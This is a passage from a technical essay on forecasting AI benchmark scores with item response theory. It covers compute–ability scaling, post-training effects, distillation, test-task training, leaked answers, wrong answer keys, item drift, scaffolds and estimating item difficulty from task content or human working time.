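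The backtest is weak evidence about long forecasts because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The two columns may also cover different models, because a model can have the best score of its time without having the best score for its compute.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts). For the first two, they made one forecast for a simple setup with a few standard tools and another for the best publicly reported setups.

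| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setups | Later milestone | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, best setups | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, best setups | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1, simple setup | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

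Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results published by then. The forecast of 87 per cent for January 2026 was therefore somewhat high but reasonably close. Pimpale and colleagues had expected it to be too low, because almost all the models in their data predated the shift to reasoning models. One possible cause of the overestimate is the assumed ceiling of 100 per cent, which is too high if some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

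One success on one benchmark does not validate the method, and the gap between the two setups matters at least as much as that success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks with the simple setup and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a model that predicts ability from training compute alone could not predict both scores. The better setup multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3, which equals the effect of raising ability by about 1.2 units on items with a discrimination of 1.

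### More compute for each answer

Some of the best setups give a model more chances to find a solution, which uses extra compute after training. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a programming task on each of ten independent attempts, and a reliable test identifies any correct solution. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. If the chance per attempt is 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 89 per cent.

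For a hard item, k attempts multiply the odds of success by nearly k, so ten attempts add about 2.3 units of ability when d = 1. On the easier task, they add 3.5 units. Because the gain from the same extra compute varies by item, a single correction to the model's ability can only approximate it. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, which reduces the gain.

Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. Some of their advantage comes from training that makes this extra compute useful, so the effects of training and of compute used to answer are hard to separate. The practical solution is to forecast performance under a stated budget of tokens and attempts and calibrate the items under the same budget.

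### Equal loss, different ability

OpenAI and Anthropic provided new evidence on the effect of post-training in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most methods of building AI systems use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He therefore proposed perplexity, which is equivalent to loss, as a shared measure of progress.

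A model's loss should predict its ability better than its training compute does, because loss also reflects better data and more efficient pre-training. If models with equal loss still differ widely in ability, adjusting compute for pre-training efficiency will not make it a reliable predictor.

OpenAI's models differ in this way. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). If ten times the compute adds about 10 points, as estimated earlier from Meta's models, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to about 150 times as much compute.

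*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

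Part of this flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. The held-out sample was also small. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is more reliable, since both came after the change.

Kaplan still considers loss informative. Faisal quotes him as writing that it tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4.5 fits this description. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. A forecast based on pre-training may therefore indicate the minimum a planned model will be able to do, provided that the developer's post-training is at least as good as before.

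Loss could become less informative if laboratories agreed to limit it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's objection that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to text that contains the letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be highly capable.

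### Would counting all the compute help?

The usual approximation, C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, covers pre-training only. Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning barely changes the forecast. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, log₁₀ C rises by 0.04, which corresponds to less than half a point on the index. Reinforcement learning would have to use about 150 times as much compute as pre-training for the link to explain the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

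Anthropic's figures give another reason to doubt this correction. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification that this total includes post-training, and a reply to the post notes that "most" may leave out the largest models. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

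Compute still matters a great deal, as McCandlish also stressed. The disclosure weakens forecasts based on the total compute of models from different years, because later models also have better algorithms, but it does not contradict a link between compute and ability fitted to models that one developer trained in the same way.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the benefit of the larger model's training, but its C includes only its own training compute, so it appears unusually efficient.

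Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated how quickly training methods improve. The same precaution makes sense when fitting the link between compute and ability, since the largest model in a new family usually has no stronger model to imitate. If a developer distils only its smaller models, those models lie above the line that the largest one would follow, so the fitted slope is too low. Excluding distilled models requires knowing how each model was trained, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Text written by other AI models can have a similar but weaker effect when it is part of ordinary training data.

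### Training on the kind of task being tested

Developers can also prepare models for a test without using its questions, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data because important benchmarks use that format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes models hard to compare.

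On MMLU, newer models appeared to be more accurate than older ones with the same pre-training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for differences in preparation by training the models on the test task before evaluating them. Older models gained more from this training because they had previously had less of it. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same scaling law.

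Accuracy on MMLU also began to rise at much smaller model sizes. More generally, apparent cases of emergence, where performance jumps suddenly at a certain scale, largely disappeared, including cases that researchers could not explain by the choice of scoring measure. This suggests that some small models scored near chance because they were unfamiliar with the task rather than because they lacked the knowledge.

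The correction also helps an item response model by raising small models' scores above chance, which makes more of the existing models useful for a forecast. But the forecast is for performance after every model has had the same preparation, which may differ from the score that a developer later publishes.

The correction works less well for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores, so the comparison depends on the choice of dataset. Even an official training set may match the test poorly, as with MMLU, whose training set focuses on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. The paper therefore proposes a version of the correction that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training set.

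### How a few unusual models change the slope

Each of these problems can affect some models in a fit more than others, which changes the slope. The table uses the earlier five-item example, where the true link is θ = log₁₀ C − 21 and the forecast is for 10²⁴ FLOP. The size of each disturbance is invented.

| Models used in the fit | Ability at 10²⁰ | Ability at 10²¹ | Ability at 10²² | Fitted slope | Predicted ability | Predicted score |
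|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained in the same way | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 84% |
| Smaller models badly tuned | −1.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 3.3 | 89% |
| Smaller models distilled | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 73% |
| Only the largest trained on the test task | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.9 | 95% |

In the last row, the forecast is too high even if the planned model also trains on the test task. That preparation would raise its ability from 3.0 to 3.5, but the fitted line gives 3.9 because it counts the benefit of preparation as a benefit of compute.

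### A higher line or a steeper one?

When a developer improves its training method for all models, α rises. β stays the same if the improvement is equal at every model size, but rises if larger models benefit more. The table compares two possible new methods.

| | Ability at 10²¹ FLOP | Ability at 10²² FLOP | Ability at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| New method, higher intercept | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
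| New method, slope of 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Suppose the developer trains one model with the new method at 10²² FLOP and measures an ability of 1.3. This single measurement fits a change in the intercept and a change in the slope equally well. If the intercept has changed, adding 0.3 to the old line corrects the forecast at every level of compute, but if the slope has changed, the same correction gives 3.3 at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.9.

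A second model at 10²¹ FLOP would settle the question only if measurements were exact. If abilities deviate from the line by about 0.3, as in the earlier example, a slope estimated from two models a factor of ten apart in compute has a standard error of 0.42, larger than the change in slope. With a hundredfold difference in compute, the standard error falls to 0.21. Detecting even a 30 per cent change in slope therefore requires several new models over a wide range of compute.

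Reinforcement learning may have changed both the intercept and the slope of the relationship between ability and pre-training compute. Epoch AI's forecasting tests favoured a separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and improved faster. But those tests measured trends over time, so rapidly growing investment in reinforcement learning could explain the faster improvement even if the slope on pre-training compute didn't change.

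### Adding the missing causes to the link

One repair is to give each cause its own term:

θ = α + β log C + ρ log R + κ log I

where R is the compute used for reinforcement learning, I is the compute used per answer, and ρ and κ measure their effects. Models without reinforcement learning need a separate intercept, since log 0 is undefined. Unlike adding R to C, this equation allows a small amount of reinforcement learning to have a large effect.

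The effects of pre-training compute C and reinforcement learning compute R can be separated only if C and R vary independently. If every developer uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, log₁₀ R always equals log₁₀ C − 1, and many combinations of β and ρ fit equally well. Developers also rarely publish R, but they could run the experiments themselves by applying different amounts of reinforcement learning to the same set of pre-trained models.

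Outsiders can use the release date as a stand-in for everything that improves over time. Ivanov did this with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenisation. Together they explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

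At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Scores at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain came from something other than lower loss. A forecast based on loss alone would fall about 7 points further behind each year.

Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and got similar results with each. This partly answers the concern that OpenAI's loss figures reflect a growing focus on code. But the estimate is based on few models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones. Using a date also combines the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and training on the test task, so the forecast assumes that their combined effect will keep growing at the same rate.

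### Fitting recent models separately

A forecaster can also discard models from before a major change in method and refit the link between training compute and ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's loss over time with two straight lines that meet at February 2026. A single line would have hidden the recent acceleration. In their September 2024 test, Ho and colleagues forecast too low, partly because no such break was yet visible in their data.

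Fitting only recent models makes the slope less precise. If models are evenly spaced along the horizontal axis, keeping only the most recent half also halves the range they cover, and the standard error of the slope nearly triples. A compromise is to let the intercept change between periods but use one slope for both. This keeps most of the precision if the new method helps models of all sizes equally.

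### Wider and lopsided intervals

Refitting or bootstrapping cannot account for a method not yet invented, so the forecast interval has to allow for one. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench already spanned almost eight years, and they warned that a shift to reasoning models might invalidate the forecast.

Past changes in method give an idea of the necessary width. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 index points, which equal 1 unit of ability in the five-item example, then the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals 2.2 units. The same gain would raise the predicted score of a model trained with 10²² FLOP from 46 to 87 per cent.

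Most of the extra width should go above the central forecast, because developers usually keep a new method only if it improves their models. Kaplan's description of loss as a lower bound also supports this. An interval from 46 to 87 per cent is too wide for many decisions, but a developer can narrow it by applying the planned post-training to several smaller models before training the large one.

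## Do difficulties measured on today's models hold for stronger ones?

Item difficulties change little when researchers recalibrate them on similar models. Forecasts depend on those difficulties also holding for models stronger than any in the calibration population, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they do. Truong and colleagues calibrate each item once and reuse its difficulty z and discrimination d for every later model. In their forecast, a stronger model differs from a weaker one only in its ability θ.

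The two-parameter model ranks language models in the same order on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that real models can differ systematically in which items favour them. These differences largely average out over a long benchmark if they are unrelated to strength, but they will bias the forecast if strong models find particular kinds of items easier or harder than their ability suggests.

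### Equally able, but unequal on one item

Psychometricians test this assumption by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of success on an item. Suppose a group of older models and a group of newer ones both have an ability of 1, judging by all the other items. If the older models succeed on this item 50 per cent of the time and the newer ones 80 per cent, its difficulty d is 1 for the older group and −0.4 for the newer one. Psychometricians call such a change over time parameter drift.

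To put both groups on one scale, the test needs anchor items, which are assumed to be equally difficult for both. It can't detect a shift that affects all items equally, because that looks the same as a difference in ability. For the same reason, such a shift is harmless in a forecast.

Dhar and colleagues used the method to compare translated versions of two benchmarks with the English originals, so the groups are languages. The same hundred or so models answered every version. For each language, Dhar and colleagues calibrated the items separately, used the quarter with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, and tested the rest for a shift.

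| | Arithmetic problems (MGSM) | Multiple-choice questions (Global MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range between languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Among the items with significant differential item functioning (DIF), the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and only 0.1 for discrimination. Random error doesn't explain the difference, since estimates from two halves of the model pool agreed well within each language.

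These figures measure the effect of translating the questions, so they don't estimate what happens when models get stronger. They show, however, that a third to a half of the items can shift substantially even when the overall order of difficulty is partly preserved. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and Dhar and colleagues warn that larger ones could change the rankings of both difficulty and discrimination.

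Comparisons between groups of models are rarer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the search for DIF across model families as still at an early stage. Weak and strong models are harder to compare because the two groups have no equally able members. Comparing large old models with small new ones of the same ability would be more practical. If item difficulties differ between these two groups, then how a model acquired its ability matters, and a line fitted to old models may not hold for new ones.

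### Stable among similar models

Some studies report that difficulty rankings are almost perfectly stable when the set of models changes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) recalibrated its items on random subsets of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its models, and the rank correlations with the full calibration were between 0.998 and 1. *RIDE* (2025) added five models to an original 35 and found that the difficulty ranking barely changed.

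These checks, like Paquin and Jain's random split of MMLU models, show only that the estimates are stable within one population. A random subset has the same mix of weak and strong models as the full set, and the 35 original models still dominate the estimates after five are added. A more relevant test would calibrate the items separately on the weaker and stronger halves of the models and compare the results.

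An older study gives some reason to expect that difficulties will differ for stronger models. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared difficulties estimated from people's answers with those estimated from machine-learning models' answers. The two agreed better when the models were more complex, so the difficulties depended on which models had answered.

### Wrong answer keys

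When an item's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Such items cap the benchmark score, and the best models may do worse on them than weak models that guess.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and three contain factual multiple-choice questions. They first estimated the models' abilities from about 16,300 items on which stronger models generally did better. They then held these abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the answer key rises towards 100 per cent as ability grows, and in the other it falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, the item's answer key is suspect.

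The method flagged 874 items, about 5 per cent of those it could analyse. Leaving aside items with no single best answer, 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong answer key. Among all flagged items, 81 per cent had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3 per cent of unflagged items. The flagged share was below 1 per cent for multiple-choice mathematics questions but 32 per cent for one set of chat comparisons. Many errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others had passed unchanged from one benchmark to the next.

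The 95 per cent figure is less certain than it looks because the check relies on much the same evidence as the method. GPT-5.4 labelled keys as wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the answers alone don't show whether a key is wrong or strong models have made the same plausible mistake.

A better model may avoid the mistake, but greater ability won't help it match a wrong key. If the hardest item in the five-item example had a wrong key that no model matched, the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP would fall from 84 to 74 per cent, while the score of the largest existing model would fall by less than half a percentage point.

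Finding wrong answer keys also takes many models, including some strong ones. With all 114 models, 98 per cent of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, compared with 90 per cent with 29 models and 71 per cent with seven. It is therefore hard to tell wrong keys from difficult questions on a new benchmark that only weak models have attempted.

### Leaked answers

If test answers leak into the training data, a model can reproduce them whatever its ability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 open-ended items, all with z = 0 and d = 1. A model with an ability of 0 should solve 50 of them. If it has memorised the answers to 20, it gets those right and half of the other 80, for a total of 60, and its estimated ability rises to 0.4. If ten times the compute adds one unit of ability, the leak raises the estimate as much as training with 2.5 times the compute would.

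Leaked answers can also make the estimated link between compute and ability too steep, as training on the test task can. The largest models are often the newest, so their web text is more likely to contain the answers. If the models used to calibrate an item have seen its answer, the item will also look easier than it will be for a model that has not.

A leak affects particular items, whereas training on the test task helps with a whole type of question. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) could therefore reveal the leak, if enough of the anchor items have not leaked.

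Errors in an answer key make some leaks easier to spot, because a model that has learned the key will repeat them. Land and Bikel found one possible case among six reward models, which are trained to judge other models' answers. On preference items with suspect keys, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. It may have seen test items by accident, since its training data included 40 million comparisons drawn from public datasets, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which without the training data, and they treat the high agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a leak.

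### New prompts and tools

Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the compute used per answer and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). If a new setup makes every item easier by the same amount, a forecaster can treat it as a change in ability and keep the item difficulties unchanged. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems, does this in its calibration by treating each of 52 combinations of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker.

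Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, go further and split ability into two parts:

probability of success = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − z)

They tested this equation on programming agents built from new pairings of familiar models and scaffolds. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equation scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Predicting from each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839. An item response model fitted to data that included the held-out results scored 0.949 and 0.935, so the equation's simple addition loses very little accuracy.

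This is encouraging for existing scaffolds, most of which offer similar tools. A tool that helps with only some items would change how difficult they are relative to the rest. A calculator, for instance, makes long multiplication trivial but helps little with a proof. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding model and scaffold effects may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

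### Hard items that only weaker models have tried

The upper part of a forecast curve depends mainly on items that existing models fail, and these failures show that the items are hard but not how hard. An item that no model has solved has no finite difficulty estimate. Even a 2 per cent success rate on the hardest of the five items in the earlier example was compatible with forecasts from 76 to 94 per cent.

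The estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably also too high, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the scores are on the "flat part of the sigmoid".

The shape of the curve helps explain why. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark with d = 1 is 2 per cent, which puts the difficulty 3.9 units above the model's ability. A measured score of 1 per cent would raise the difficulty estimate by 0.7, while a measured score of 3 per cent would lower it by only 0.4, so errors of the same size in both directions push the average estimate up. Near 50 per cent, a one-point error in either direction moves the estimate by 0.04.

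Some developers keep only questions that current models get wrong, which can add to the problem. If each of three models has a 20 per cent chance of solving an item, all three will fail it about half the time, and the item will enter the benchmark. Calibrating on those same answers would make the item look much harder than it is. Fresh answers from the same models would avoid this particular error.

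Overestimated difficulties make the forecast for a stronger model too low, while undetected wrong answer keys make it too high. The two errors could cancel, but a forecaster can't check this until stronger models have attempted the items.

### Why predicting held-out tasks is easier

In one large study, item response models appear to predict performance on unseen tasks well. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* introduced WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. The paper's method estimated a general ability and three further abilities for each model, and chose items adaptively. Using a model's answers to 16 items, the method predicted its scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error fell below 6.

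However, the held-out tasks were new only to the models being tested. In each of 20 trials, the researchers randomly chose 55 models for calibration and 10 for testing. The calibration models had answered every item, including those in the held-out tasks, so the difficulties were already known.

The random split also gave each test model only a 1 in 56 chance of being better than all 55 calibration models. For nearly every test model, at least one stronger model had already helped to calibrate the hard items, so the study rarely tested predictions for models stronger than those used in calibration. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which have recently advanced the frontier.

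The average error can also be low even when errors for unusual models are large. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores for 84 models, found that the error varied about 40-fold across models.

The WILD dataset is public, so researchers could run a stricter test on it. They could calibrate the items on the 55 weakest models, use easy items to estimate the abilities of the 10 strongest, and then predict those models' scores on hard items.

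### Estimating difficulty from the task itself

Predicting a task's difficulty from its content avoids having to wait for a model to succeed at it. Ge and colleagues did this for programming tasks. They fitted a one-parameter item response model to the results of existing agents, then used a regression to predict the resulting difficulties from features of the tasks. In one version, a language model rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires and how easily an agent can check its work. In another, the features were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

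The table gives the AUC for the version with ratings. The first column of results uses only the average success rate of each agent or model. The last column comes from an item response model fitted to data that included the answers it was predicting.

| Predicted tasks | Average success rate | Difficulty predicted from content | Difficulty fitted to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
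| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Entire new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Entire new benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

In each row, the ratings close between 30 and 54 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns. Adding embeddings generally improved predictions a little on new tasks but worsened them on new benchmarks. Much of the useful information came from material other than the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 when the rating model's input was only the statement and 0.845 when it also included the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. Benchmark designers have all of this material before any agent attempts the task.

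Like decision accuracy, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If all the predicted difficulties were 2 units too low, AUC would not change, but the forecast for an agent with a 27 per cent chance of success on a typical task would be 73 per cent. Ge and colleagues describe the difficulties predicted for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate.

This kind of error does occur when language models judge difficulty for people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models' rankings were useful, but their estimates were systematically wrong in level and spread. Known difficulties for a few questions could correct these errors, but they are hard to obtain for a benchmark that is too hard for today's models.

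### Estimating difficulty from human working time

The time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty without depending on AI models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter item response model to results from several agent benchmarks, then related the difficulties to human working times on METR's 170 tasks, which range from single steps on a computer to research engineering. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time and explained 81 per cent of its variance. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times the human time.

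Liu and colleagues wanted to predict human time from models' results, but a forecaster who wants difficulties for unsolved tasks has to predict difficulty from human time. Inverting their line would make a task that takes people ten times as long 2.8 units harder, which is too much because the tasks don't lie exactly on the line. Regressing difficulty on time with the same data would give about 2.3 units.

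The relationship held fairly well on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times followed the order of the human time categories, which run from under 15 minutes to over four hours. On Cybench, 92.3 per cent of the predictions were between half and twice the time people took to solve the task, although they explained only 45 per cent of the variance. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the same human times, both models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times.

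Errors of this size matter for individual tasks. METR's tasks had a discrimination of about 3.9, so an error of one unit in difficulty, equivalent to a factor of 2.26 in human time, can turn a 50 per cent chance of success into 98 per cent. Over a whole benchmark, errors in both directions would partly cancel.

The Cybench test left out the tasks that no model had solved, because Liu and colleagues considered their difficulty estimates too unreliable. Forecasters most need an independent estimate of difficulty for those tasks, so the linear relationship between difficulty and human completion time is untested where it would be most useful. People would also still have to complete those tasks to provide the times.

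Despite these errors, a difficulty estimate based on content or human time could improve on the usual prior for an item that no model has solved. In the earlier example of an item that three models failed, a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gave a difficulty of 0.9. If the estimate from content or human time were 3, a prior centred on 3 with the same standard deviation would give 3.2. If that was too high, later successes would lower it. The prior's standard deviation should be based on how large the errors in such estimates were for tasks that models have since solved.
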